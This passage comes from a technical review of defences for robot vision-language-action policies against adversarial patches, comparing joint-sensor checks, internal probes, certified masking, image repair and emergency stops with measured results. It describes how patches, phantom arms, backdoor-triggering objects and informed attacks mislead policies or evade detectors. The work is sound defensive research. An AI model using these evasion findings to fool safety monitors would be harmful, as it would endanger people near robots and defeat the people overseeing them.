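2. Calculate where each point is in space from the current joint angles.
3. Project the points into the image, using the camera's measured position and lens settings.
4. Mark every image tile that contains at least one of the points as part of the expected robot region.

The check also has to find where the model's features place the robot. Wang, Li and Xu took 1,000 clean frames from each LIBERO suite and collected the encoder's features for tiles inside and outside the expected region. They described each group by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. For a new tile with features z, the squared distance from the robot group is

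D_robot(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This works like an ordinary squared distance, except that differences count for less in directions where robot features vary a lot. A tile's robot-likeness is D_background − D_robot. A softmax function converts these values into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the most robot-like tiles.

The mismatch score is then

D = √(Σ wₖ rₖ²)

where wₖ is the weight of tile k, and rₖ is its distance from the nearest tile in the expected region, or 0 if it lies inside. If 1% of the weight falls five tiles away, the score is √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5 tiles. If a patch attracts 40% of the weight to a spot eight tiles away, the score is √(0.4 × 64), or about 5.1. Suppressing the real arm's features also raises the score, because the weights still have to add up to 1 and therefore move to other tiles.

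After an alarm, the method finds the tiles outside the expected region that contribute most to the mismatch. It blocks the encoder's attention to them one by one until the score falls below the threshold or the number of blocked tiles reaches a limit. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four suites and the average task success without and with this defence.

| In view | OpenVLA AUROC | OpenVLA success, without → with | π0 AUROC | π0 success, without → with |
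|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 68% → 68% | – | 92% → 92% |
| UADA | 0.998 | 0% → 64% | – | – |
| UPA | 0.990 | 5% → 62% | – | – |
| TMA | 0.998 | 0% → 65% | – | – |
| UMA | 0.999 | 0% → 61% | – | – |
| EDPA | 0.995 | 0% → 62% | 0.998 | 82% → 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.999 | 0% → 63% | 0.986 | 76% → 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0.992 | 2% → 62% | 0.998 | 21% → 89% |
| Phantom robot | 0.974 | 4% → 60% | 0.950 | 45% → 83% |

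The defence restored most of the lost performance in every row. The phantom robot was the hardest for it to detect, though Jedi and LGS had done little better than chance on it. At a 1% false alarm rate, the defence would catch about two thirds of phantom frames for OpenVLA and half for π0, by the bell-curve estimate used earlier for Jedi.

Wang, Li and Xu chose the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They pasted random noise patches into clean images and allowed at most 5% of these to set off the alarm. With that threshold, the check caught 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarm rates on clean frames of 1.7% and 0.9%. At five frames a second, those rates mean about 300 and 160 false alarms an hour. The false alarms did no measurable harm in these trials because the robot kept working with a few tiles blocked.

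On the real WidowX arm, the check detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts. The arm completed 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence. With only 20 attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, and Wang, Li and Xu give no false alarm rate for the real arm.

### When the joint check goes wrong

Changes in lighting and background caused few problems. With the detector's settings unchanged, AUROC stayed above 0.9 for every attack and suite in LIBERO-Plus. It also stayed above 0.9 when the patch lay only one or two tiles from the robot.

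The check depends on accurate camera calibration. Rotating the simulated camera by 3° without updating the calibration caused enough mismatch to separate the shifted images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. At 5°, the AUROC was about 0.95. The check is therefore useful for detecting that someone has knocked the camera, but the operator would have to recalibrate before relying on it to detect patches again. A second robot that belongs in the workspace could also trigger the check, unless the expected region includes that robot's arm.

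The check may miss a patch on the gripper, because robot-like features inside the expected region add nothing to the score, however strange they are. Tae and Lee's attack on π0 would be a good test because it put its patch in the part of the wrist camera's image where the gripper appears.

Wang, Li and Xu tested two kinds of informed attack. One penalized UADA for changing the real arm's features, and the other penalized it for the mismatch score itself. With a weak penalty, the patch still disrupted OpenVLA, but the check caught it. Once the penalty was strong enough to hide the patch, the attack worked hardly better than random noise.

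These results are encouraging, especially since the second attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. But both attacks were variants of UADA, tested only on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. An attacker starting from UADA has to give up the robot-like features that apparently make its patches effective, a trade-off that would not apply to attacks that work without those features.

### Attacks on the object instead of the arm

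Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that their check can't stop an attack that changes how the policy perceives an object but not how it perceives the robot. If the policy mistakes a patterned mat for the bowl, the arm still appears where the joint readings place it. They argue that such attacks may need detailed knowledge of the task and so transfer less well.

Liu, Lin and colleagues found some evidence against that argument. They optimised their 25 cm patch on one policy and placed it under an object that a different policy, π0, had to handle. π0's average success rate fell from 93% to about 25%, compared with 76% for a random pattern in the same place. With the optimised patches at three other spots on the table, its success rate was 50% to 83%. The attacker has to know which object the robot will handle, but could often guess by watching the robot.

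Liu, Lin and colleagues also ran trials with two objects. When they moved one version of the patch under the second object, five policies together completed only 10 of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so it could evidently still control its arm for that part of the task. This suggests that the patch mainly disturbed the handling of the second object. It is unclear whether the joint check would have detected the attack, because they didn't measure robot-like features.

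*UniTexture* (2026) optimises a single texture for an object's surface and applies it unchanged across tasks, which also weakens the claim that object attacks must be specific to one task.

### Comparing movement over time

A check can also compare successive images with the robot's movements. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses the joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the image and which way it should move. It then locates the gripper in the actual image and compares its movement with the prediction. If the joints have turned but the picture hasn't changed, for example, the camera is probably delivering an old frame. The system combines such differences with image timestamps in a risk score and chooses a response to suit the type of fault.

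Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea on π0 with 2,000 attempts for each condition. A checker pattern blended into both camera images reduced the success rate from 93.0% to 49.3%, and ActFovea raised it to 90.3%. When both cameras lagged three frames behind, ActFovea raised the success rate from 76.2% to 86.0%. When the images froze completely, the system brought every attempt to a controlled stop, and the robot carried out an average of two more actions after detection, compared with about 259 without the stopping mechanism.

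The result for the checker pattern says little about printed patches. The pattern was semi-transparent and only appeared after a short clean period, so the system could estimate what lay underneath with

clean = (seen − α × pattern) / (1 − α)

where α is the pattern's opacity. If α is 0.5, the pattern's brightness is 0.8 and the camera image shows 0.6, the clean brightness is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.4. An opaque print has an α of 1, which makes the denominator zero, so the formula can't recover anything. The system also expects a new region to stay in a stable position, whereas a sheet on the table moves through the wrist camera's image. If the sheet was there from the start, there is no clean image to compare it with.

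More fundamentally, comparing movements does not reveal a wrong command that the arm carries out correctly. If a patch makes the policy swing the arm smoothly to the left, the commands, joint readings and images all show the same movement. They also match when a patch freezes the arm, because no movement is expected. ActFovea's additional checks on the planned actions might catch an abrupt or crooked movement, but a smooth movement to the wrong place could pass.

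The trials also show how much a detector's usefulness depends on the system's response to a detection. When Yu and colleagues removed the image-repair options but kept the rest of the system running, success with the checker pattern dropped to 16.0%, compared with 49.3% with no protection.

### A detector inside the model

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, look for the patch in the model's internal activity. They average the representations of all the input tokens at one layer of π0.5, which gives a list h of 2,048 numbers. A linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, then calculates the probability of a patch:

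p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on clean and attacked attempts, and σ converts the sum into a probability. When that probability is above a threshold, the system weakens an internal feature that tends to be active when a patch is in view. Horiba and colleagues found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once.

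An October 2026 test of this used UADA patches that appeared three or ten times per attempt, for ten frames each time. The probe caught 82% to 85% of attacked frames, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Weakening the feature helped much less. π0.5's success rose from 26.0% to 32.4% with ten appearances and from 46.8% to 49.2% with three, though the second gain could be due to chance even with 500 attempts. The gains on SmolVLA, a second robot model, were at most 1.4 percentage points, and its success on clean images fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

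A paper patch on a table usually stays in view. When the patch was visible throughout, the defence lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%. Even perfect detection would not have helped, because constantly weakening the feature lowered success to 7.4%. The probe may therefore be worth keeping as an alarm, but weakening the feature in response isn't suitable for a patch that stays in view.

The probe's results also depend on the kind of patch it was trained on. The one trained on UADA patches flagged every patch of random noise, but only 6% of plain white patches and 2% of black ones. It may have partly learned to detect busy texture, in which case it would share the texture filters' weakness against smooth patches.

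Horiba and colleagues trained another probe on an ordinary picture of a gripper. The picture was more harmful than the UADA patch, cutting π0.5's success rate to 4.4% when it appeared ten times. The probe caught every frame containing the picture in a separate test, and the defence raised the success rate to 33.6%. But the probe also flagged 9.45% of clean frames, or about 1,700 an hour at five frames a second. An internal detector can evidently learn to recognise an ordinary-looking attack, but the operator would need examples of that attack and a way to handle the false alarms.

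### Covering every possible position

The checks described so far could all miss a new attack. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defense for image classifiers, covers parts of the image with masks arranged so that at least one always hides the whole patch, wherever it is and whatever it looks like.

Take a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, can start at pixels 0, 2 and 3. No position lets the patch escape all three. In general, masks of width M placed s pixels apart will cover any patch of width P if

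P ≤ M − s + 1

A patch that sticks out past the right edge of one mask must start at or after the left edge of the next. The same rule applies vertically, so a grid of masks covers every position in the image.

Xiang and colleagues apply the masks in two rounds. If a classifier labels the clean image correctly with every pair of masks, they can prove that it gives the right label under any patch of the allowed size. They could prove this for 62.1% of ImageNet photographs with a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy under attack with such a patch is therefore at least 62.1%, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the defence.

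A robot's actions are continuous numbers, so two masked images will rarely produce exactly the same output. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) therefore requires only approximate agreement. It covers part of the image with one mask and records the policy's action. It then adds every possible second mask in turn and measures how far the action changes, compared with the usual change for that pair of masks on clean images. If all the changes stay within a tolerance, the robot carries out the action from the image with one mask.

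At least one of the second masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the chosen action is close to one that the policy computed without seeing any part of the patch. This holds even if the first mask missed the patch, and it holds for any patch that fits inside a square of the allowed size, whether the patch is smooth, garish or a picture of a robot arm.

### What the certificate guarantees

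An action that passes this test is certified, and an attempt is certified if all its actions pass. But an action can be close to the patch-free one and still be wrong, because the policy may have made a mistake even without the patch or the masks may have hidden the bowl. Small deviations can also add up over many steps. To guarantee task success, Lu, Peng and colleagues must also assume that every attempt whose actions stay within tolerance succeeds.

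The table gives average results in LIBERO. The textures come from Tex3D, which recolours the object the robot is meant to handle. The OpenVLA version had extra training on masked images.

| Policy | Success with patch | Success and certificate with patch | Success with texture | Success and certificate with texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
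| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Lu, Peng and colleagues measured these percentages under particular attacks, and a different patch could cause more actions to fail the test, so the percentages aren't lower limits like the one for PatchCleanser. When an action fails, the robot uses the most consistent action it has found, with no guarantee. The certificate covers what the robot did in an attempt that passed, but doesn't guarantee beforehand that an attempt will pass.

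The texture results are surprising, because a mask that hides the whole texture also hides the object. The policy may still reach to the right place because LIBERO's objects start in similar positions each time. If so, the method would do worse on a real table, where objects' positions vary more.

On a real arm running π0.5, the patch reduced success from nine of ten attempts to four. The defence raised it to six, and three of those six had a certificate for every action. With only ten attempts per condition, the difference between four and six could easily be chance.

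Clean attempts can also fail the test. Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance so that up to half of clean attempts may contain at least one action without a certificate. If an operator treated each missing certificate as an alarm, those attempts could all be interrupted. A looser tolerance would reduce the interruptions, but the certified action could then differ more from the action the robot would take without a patch.

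### Patch size and computing cost

The guarantee covers patches only up to the chosen size, and larger patches need more masks. The next table assumes a 224 × 224 image, masks 75 pixels wide, and runs done one after another at OpenVLA's speed of about 170 milliseconds each. The time is shortest when the first mask tried passes the test and longest when every mask fails at its last comparison.

| Widest patch covered | Share of image | Masks | Shortest time per decision | Longest time per decision |
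|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 pixels | 2.9% | 25 | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 49 | 9 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 60 pixels | 7.2% | 121 | 21 seconds | 42 minutes |

Processing many masked images at once on several graphics cards would shorten these times, and a policy that plans many actions per image makes fewer decisions. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of masked images for classifiers, so the computation needed for certification grows only linearly with the number of masks. It leaves video and patches of unknown size, both of which a robot must handle, to future work.

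The size limit is a particular problem for the wrist camera because a patch looks larger as the camera approaches it. A patch 38 pixels wide at 80 cm is about 120 pixels wide at 25 cm, so it can be within the limit at the start of a reach and far outside it at the end. The guarantee would not apply even at the start to a patterned tablecloth, or to two patches too far apart for one mask to cover both.

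### Pairing a check with a texture filter

The joint check is the best candidate to run beside a texture filter. It uses features that the policy's encoder already computes, and it can catch an ordinary-looking arm that the filter misses. The filter, in turn, may catch a garish patch that affects only how the robot handles an object. Horiba and colleagues' probe adds almost no computing time, but an operator would need to train it on suitable attacks. ActFovea is more useful for frozen or delayed cameras. CertVLA is too slow to check every image on most robots, but it could check a suspicious one while the arm is still.

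Running two detectors also combines their false alarms. If a texture filter flags 1% of clean frames, the joint check flags 1.7%, and their errors are independent, an alarm triggered by either one would flag about 2.7%. Requiring both to agree would cut this to 0.017% but miss the phantom robot and every other attack that only one of them can detect.

The pair would probably still miss an ordinary-looking object that misleads the policy about its target. Lee and colleagues' mustard bottle draws the gripper towards itself, but the arm is always where the joint sensors report it to be. A texture filter might flag the finely detailed version of the bottle, but a smoother version could get past both checks. A card with a written instruction, or a plain blue mug that triggers a backdoor, could do the same. The natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* are harder to judge because they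 may or may not create robot-like features. Running the joint check on recordings of these attacks would show how large the remaining gap is.

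## Trials of repairing a flagged image while the robot works

Once a filter has flagged part of an image, the robot could remove that part, pass the altered image to its policy and carry on. Unlike a photo classifier, which needs only one good repair, a robot needs a good repair at every step, and the repairs must not hide the object it is about to pick up.

### Compressing or blurring every image

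The simplest repair, which needs no detector, is to compress or blur every image to try to destroy the detail that makes a patch work. In June 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA with patches computed from the first 30 frames of each attempt. Without either treatment, an average of 81.0% of attempts failed across the four LIBERO suites, compared with 79.2% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2% with a Gaussian blur of radius 2.

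Their trial on a real arm suggests why. They stood a printed patch 18 cm wide facing the camera, and the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts per condition. A pattern that still works after being printed and photographed probably doesn't depend on the detail that a mild blur removes. Stronger treatment can't be relied on either, since the natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* still worked after very heavy compression.

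### Three local repairs on the same tasks

A local repair changes only the suspicious region of an image. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared three local repairs on OpenVLA, using all 40 tasks in the four suites. They tested each task with two starting layouts and three patch positions, for a total of 240 attempts per patch condition and 80 with no patch. The patches were 50 pixels wide and stayed in the same place in the image, in the background.

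The first repair was PAD, which blacks out regions that don't fit their surroundings. The second was APEX, which Wang, Ni and colleagues built for object detectors (*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, 2026). APEX looks for regions that still stand out after blurring, because natural textures tend to lose contrast while patches keep their abrupt blocks of colour. It combines this with a map of unusual edges, then outlines the region with a segmentation model and fills it in with an inpainting network. The third was Zhu and colleagues' own method, RECLAIM.

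The table gives task success with a UADA patch in view, except in the top row:

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no repair | 85.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Patch, no repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, PAD | 26.7% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| Patch, APEX | – | 41.7% | 53.3% | – | 47.5% |
| Patch, RECLAIM | 38.3% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |

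APEX did worst on the two suites its average covers, where PAD averaged 59.2% and RECLAIM 67.5%. Its average is higher than PAD's overall average only because it leaves out the other suites. This may not be a fair test of APEX, because the original version searches in and around the objects that a detector is supposed to find. A robot policy doesn't output such objects, and these patches lay in the background.

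RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to the patch. It did about as well against EDPA (53.8%) and UPA-RFAS (54.6%), but worse against UPA (38.3%). It barely helped NORA, a smaller robot model, whose success rate was 61.3% without a patch, 37.1% with a UADA patch, and 40.1% with the patch and RECLAIM. Even that gain is uncertain, because the exact figure of 40.12% can't come from 240 attempts (96 successes would give 40.00% and 97 would give 40.42%). The patched runs with and without RECLAIM may therefore not cover the same attempts.

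All of these results come from simulation, but Wang, Li and Xu also used a real arm to try the repair that goes with their joint-sensor check.

### How RECLAIM chooses a region and a treatment

A patch that works tends to draw the policy's attention, so RECLAIM uses that attention to find it. Every 20 control steps, it makes a "full decision":

1. It measures how much attention the visual encoder gives each part of the image and divides the running mean by the standard deviation. A tile that averages 2% of the attention with a standard deviation of 0.2% scores 10. A tile that averages 3% but varies by 1.5% scores only 2.
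2. It uses the joint readings to work out where the arm and gripper appear, and lowers the scores there by up to 63%.
3. It draws boxes around the areas that still score highly and keeps at most five.
4. It tries up to nine treatments on each box, including blurring, filling with grey and inpainting from the surroundings, and runs the policy on each altered image.
5. It keeps a treatment only if a different kind of treatment on the same box leaves the attention outside the box similarly distributed.
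6. It applies the treatment with the best score, or leaves the image alone if none qualifies.

The score is

J = r + 0.3 · ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

Here r is the fraction by which the treatment reduces attention on the box, ΔH is the fall in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is a constant set using normal images. If the box drew 20% of the attention before treatment and 4% after, r is 0.8. The second term lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the score depends mostly on attention.

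RECLAIM then applies the same treatment for the next 19 steps, unless the arm moves over the box or the policy's output looks invalid. When Zhu and colleagues made RECLAIM choose again at every step, success under attack dropped to 4.2%, and the overlap between the treated area and the patch fell from 51% to 17% of their combined area. Having several treatments to choose from mattered less than keeping the choice fixed. With only inpainting, success was 47.9%, five percentage points below the full method, and that difference could be chance.

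RECLAIM could mistake the bowl the robot has to pick up for a patch, because the bowl also attracts steady attention and covering it would reduce that attention. The other conditions make this mistake less likely, but none of them establishes whether the box contains a patch or a bowl. Zhu and colleagues also report no test against an attacker who knows about RECLAIM. Such an attacker could try to make a patch that draws less attention, or draws it less steadily.

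### When the repair does the damage

RECLAIM has no separate alarm, so it can alter images that contain no patch. Average success on clean images fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.5%, but success in the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%.

That drop, from 10 to 6 of 20 attempts, could easily be chance, but two control conditions make that less likely. Zhu and colleagues pasted in a plain grey square or a square of shuffled patch pixels, and neither had much effect on the undefended robot. With RECLAIM on, success in the Long suite fell by 25 percentage points in both conditions, with 60 attempts in each. The team suggests that small repair errors add up over a long task.

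RECLAIM also did harm outside the long tasks. With the grey square in view, it lowered success in the Spatial suite from 80.0% to 58.3%, while success in the Goal suite rose from 61.7% to 76.7%. An average over the suites hides both changes. The grey square may be the most relevant condition for an operator, since a robot will encounter far more harmless sheets of paper than adversarial patches.

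When Zhu and colleagues skipped the scoring and filled every proposed box with grey, the results were much worse, with only 7.1% of attempts under attack succeeding. Steady attention alone is therefore a poor guide to what to remove. The boxes may have hidden objects the robot needed, or they may have missed much of the patch, but the published figures don't show which.

Even the full method often covers the wrong pixels. On average, it covered 79% of the patch and altered 6.9% of the image. For a patch that fills 5% of the image, roughly 40% of the altered pixels were outside the patch, compared with about 60% for PAD.

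Repairing only when a detector raises an alarm can avoid some of this damage. Horiba and colleagues tested this with their own repair, which weakens a feature inside π0.5 instead of changing the image. Success on clean images fell from 54.4% to 35.2% when they applied the repair all the time, but was 54.6% when they applied it only after an alarm. The benefit depends on a low false alarm rate, because a texture filter that constantly flags a patterned tablecloth would keep the repair on.

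Task success fell when Lu, Peng and colleagues enlarged the masks in their certified defence but kept the number of masks the same. It fell much more for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0, so an operator can't assume that a mask one policy tolerates will be harmless to another.

### What the arm does while the computer works

Zhu and colleagues timed the repairs on RTX 4090 graphics cards. The last column is the average time per step multiplied by 280, the maximum number of steps for an attempt in the Object suite.

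| Repair | Average time per step | Time for 280 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 s | 1.2 minutes |
| RECLAIM | 0.55 s | 2.6 minutes |
| PAD | 2.4 s | 11 minutes |
| APEX | 6.3 s | 29 minutes |

PAD's time is for a version that Zhu and colleagues had accelerated. They estimate that the original would take 10.6 seconds per step.

RECLAIM causes long pauses that are not apparent from its average time. An ordinary step takes 0.26 seconds, but a full decision takes 5.9 seconds because RECLAIM runs the policy about 23 times. The robot would therefore alternate between working for five seconds and waiting for six until the task was done.

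The delays didn't lower any of the success rates, because LIBERO limits the number of steps per attempt and pauses the simulation between steps. On a real robot, the effect depends on the arm's controller. OpenVLA outputs small changes in position, so a controller designed for caution would finish the last change and hold the arm still. A controller that keeps following the last velocity would let the arm drift. At 10 cm per second, a drifting arm would travel about 3 cm during an ordinary step, 24 cm while PAD processed one image, and about 60 cm during a full decision by RECLAIM or one step with APEX.

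Any robot that uses these repairs should therefore hold still while they run. The repaired image will still be out of date when the arm starts again, because in 5.9 seconds a person walking at a normal pace covers about eight metres, and a part on a conveyor belt may have left the camera's view.

Policies that plan several actions from one image don't avoid the problem. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time and carries out 20 a second, so each plan lasts 0.4 seconds. The arm would run out of planned actions long before PAD had finished processing the next image.

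### How much a late repair can save

Holding still during a repair doesn't undo movements the arm made before the repair began. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of those movements in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in both camera images. They returned the simulator to different moments in the attack, removed the patches completely and let the policy use the remaining steps to try to finish the task.

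The table counts steps from when the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch normally would. Without disturbance, the policy completed every attempt included here.

| Patch removed after | Long: still completed | Goal: still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| 8 steps (0.4 s) | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| 16 steps (0.8 s) | 64.9% | 75.0% |
| 40 steps (2 s) | 36.2% | 39.3% |

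After two seconds, a perfect repair could save little more than a third of the attempts. The size of the errors alone doesn't explain the loss. As a control, Wu, Guo and colleagues added errors of the same size to the robot's actions, always in one randomly chosen direction. After 40 steps, the robot could still complete 87.0% of Long attempts and 85.4% of Goal attempts. The patch evidently leads the arm into positions that are harder to recover from, though the researchers couldn't identify why.

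The damage was mostly temporary. No object left the workspace, and every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of steps. A robot without a step limit might complete some of these tasks.

Delay had a similar effect on a policy that Wu, Guo and colleagues had retrained to work with a patch in view. It completed 47.4% of the Long attempts in that test when it took over after 8 steps, but only 20.5% when it took over after 40.

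RECLAIM's schedule leaves a gap. If someone puts down a patch just after a full decision, the arm may follow it for 19 steps before RECLAIM looks for a new region. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this in their trial, because the patch was in view from the start of each attempt. A texture filter that checks every image could close the gap by triggering a full decision as soon as it raises an alarm.

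### When repair is defensible

Repair makes most sense for slow tasks in which the arm can stand still for several seconds and the only consequence of a failed attempt is a retry. Sorting parts on a bench that nobody else uses might qualify. Repair would be unsuitable for handing tools to a person, because even with RECLAIM the robot failed 47% of attempts under attack, and a failed attempt can include unintended movements.

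The flagged region should also be small and cover nothing the robot needs to see. The policy can't reliably check this, because it would have to recognise objects in an image that may contain an adversarial patch. At a fixed workstation, an operator could mark in advance where the arm and the objects will be, and allow repairs only outside that area. If the filter flags something inside it, such as the label on the box the robot is about to grasp, the robot should halt instead.

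## Stopping, looking again and calling a person

A robot that halts whenever its filter flags something will spend much of its day standing still, but the filter is useless if the robot ignores every flag. The robot can also respond in ways that interrupt its work less than halting. The table lists the options from least to most interruption, with the closest test of each.

| Response | What the robot does | Closest test |
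|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | Saves the image and works as normal | Design advice only |
| Slow down | Carries out the policy's actions at a lower speed | Design advice only |
| Hold position | Ignores the policy and keeps its joints still under power | ActFovea's controlled stops when the camera images froze |
| Look from another angle | Moves a camera and compares the views | Face recognition and object detection in simulation |
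| Rely on other sensors | Works from joint, force or depth readings | Joint readings have exposed patches but haven't replaced the camera |
| Protective stop | Halts until someone releases it | A π0.5 policy with faulty movements |
| Ask a person | Waits for an answer before going on | Screening of written commands |

None of these tests used a texture filter to trigger the response on an arm with a patch in view, so they only show what a response can do in a related setting. The guidance on choosing and combining responses is design advice.

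### Carrying on, slowing down and holding still

Logging makes sense when a wrong movement would do little harm. It doesn't stop an attack in progress, but the operator can see from the log how often the filter reacts to ordinary objects before letting the filter interrupt the robot's work.

Slowing down shortens the distance an arm travels while the robot runs a check. An arm moving at 20 cm per second covers 40 cm during a two-second check. At 5 cm per second it covers 10 cm, and it would hit anything in its way with a sixteenth of the energy. But a policy misled by a patch still sends the slower arm to the wrong place, so slowing down helps only if another check will decide whether the arm should continue. Slowing down also does little to stop a gripper from closing too early.

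To hold position, the robot stops executing the policy's actions but keeps its motors powered so it doesn't drop what it is carrying. It should also discard any actions already planned, since a policy that plans 32 actions from one image could otherwise keep acting on the suspect image for some time. Holding does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it is a good first response to an uncertain flag. If the attacker wanted the arm to freeze, as with the patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a hold achieves that goal, so the robot should report the hold.

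Relying on sensors other than the cameras works best for getting the robot into a safe state. A policy trained on camera images can't simply run without them, but a separate, simple program could use joint and force readings to lower a held part onto a known spot. A second camera feeding the same policy is a poor substitute for these sensors, because a single printed patch can appear in both views.

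### Looking again from another angle

A patch works over a limited range of views, so a camera that moves may get a better look at the scene. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that moves the camera using two neural networks. One recognises what is in view and keeps a running summary of what the camera has seen. The other uses that summary to choose where to turn the camera next, for up to four steps.

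They tested it on 3D models of faces. The patches covered 8% of the image and were meant to make a recognition system mistake one person for another. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded across about 100 pairs of people. The second kind of patch was optimised to keep working as the camera turns by up to 15°.

| Defence | Ordinary optimised patch | Patch made for changing views |
|---|---|---|
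| None | 100% | 89% |
| Ordinary recognition, random camera movement | 5% | 77% |
| Trained recognition network, random camera movement | 19% | 31% |
| Full system | 3% | 7% |

Random movement was enough against the ordinary patch but hardly helped against the harder one. Against that patch, the system needed both a network trained to combine the views and a learned choice of where to look. A robot that only looks again from a slightly different angle could therefore make the same mistake twice and treat the agreement as confirmation.

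The results were weaker in a driving simulator with patches on billboards. One attack reduced an object detector's mean average precision from 46.6% to 30.6%, and moving the camera raised it to 39.4%, recovering a little over half of the loss.

The 2024 system chose each movement for its immediate benefit and often went back to views it had already seen. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a successor by trial and error to plan up to 16 steps. After each step it receives the reward

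r = L(before) − γ · L(after)

where L is the recognition error and γ slightly discounts later steps. Ignoring the discount, a movement that lowers the error from 0.8 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and one that raises it to 0.8 again loses the 0.3. The camera can't collect rewards by going back and forth.

In the worst case reported for attackers who knew the defence, impersonation succeeded in 7% of attempts against the new system and 9% against the old one. Attempts to avoid recognition succeeded 14% and 22% of the time. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance. The advantage over texture filters is much clearer. The corresponding worst-case rates for Local Gradient Smoothing were 49% for impersonation and 79% for avoiding recognition, and those for a version of Segment and Complete trained only on random noise were 68% and 93%.

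These figures may overstate how much moving the camera helps, because a better attack might succeed more often. Wu and colleagues found that calculating gradients through a whole sequence of views took too much memory, so their informed attacker averaged over possible camera movements instead.

Neither system controlled a robot arm. Moving a wrist camera means moving the arm, and a policy that a patch may have fooled shouldn't choose that movement. A separate program could move the arm along a short path that the operator has checked in advance, provided the space is clear.

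A second view can also show that an apparent object is only a flat picture. Suppose a camera 60 cm above a table moves 10 cm sideways, and each point in its image shifts by 200 × 10 / (distance in cm) pixels. The table shifts by 33 pixels. The top of a mug 10 cm tall is only 50 cm from the camera and shifts by 40 pixels, while a photograph of the mug lying on the table shifts by 33 pixels, the same as the table. This check could catch a printed phantom arm but not a plastic one, and it can't distinguish an adversarial patch from a magazine, because both are flat.

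### What a stop at the alarm achieved

The best evidence for stopping comes from a trial without patches. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a π0.5 policy on three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They tested six faults from ten starting states per task, for a total of 180 runs. Three faults rotated the policy's movement commands by 90°, 137° or 180°. A fourth combined the 90° rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands produced no movement. The other two pushed the robot's hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

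The monitor doesn't examine the camera image for patches. It calculates a learned risk score B from the robot's state and watches how the score changes. The score is at least 1 outside the workspace and should not rise on average while the robot behaves as expected. In its simplest form, the evidence that something is wrong is

B(now) / B(start)

If B really doesn't rise on average, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The version in the trial adapted to recent rises in the score, and its threshold rose from about 3.7 at the start of a run to 10 at the end. When the evidence crossed the threshold, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joint brakes.

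The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left the workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. Completed tasks fell from 12 to 10, so the stop prevented most unsafe movements but didn't help the robot complete more tasks. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the policy's outputs, 101 runs succeeded and only one was unsafe. With a patch, the equivalent correction would be for someone to find and remove it.

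A constant threshold of 10 left 40 runs unsafe, compared with 65 for a threshold that started much higher. The constant threshold raised an alarm in 137 runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed inside the workspace without it. Those extra stops did little harm here because nearly all the faulty runs failed anyway. None of the fault-free runs set off the alarm, but the low early threshold weakens the mathematical guarantee, which allows false alarms in up to 27% of normal runs.

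The monitor missed some cases because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct intervention can be useless if it takes too long to compute. Here, though, the monitor's calculations took only 0.43 milliseconds per step, so the delay came from waiting for evidence.

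A patch that drives the arm out of its workspace would probably register on this monitor much as a rotated command does, however smooth the patch was. A patch that freezes the arm or closes the gripper early might never trigger the alarm. The arm could also hit a person inside the workspace without leaving it. A texture filter can react before the arm moves, so it might work well alongside the monitor, but that combination is untested.

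### When stopping is unsafe

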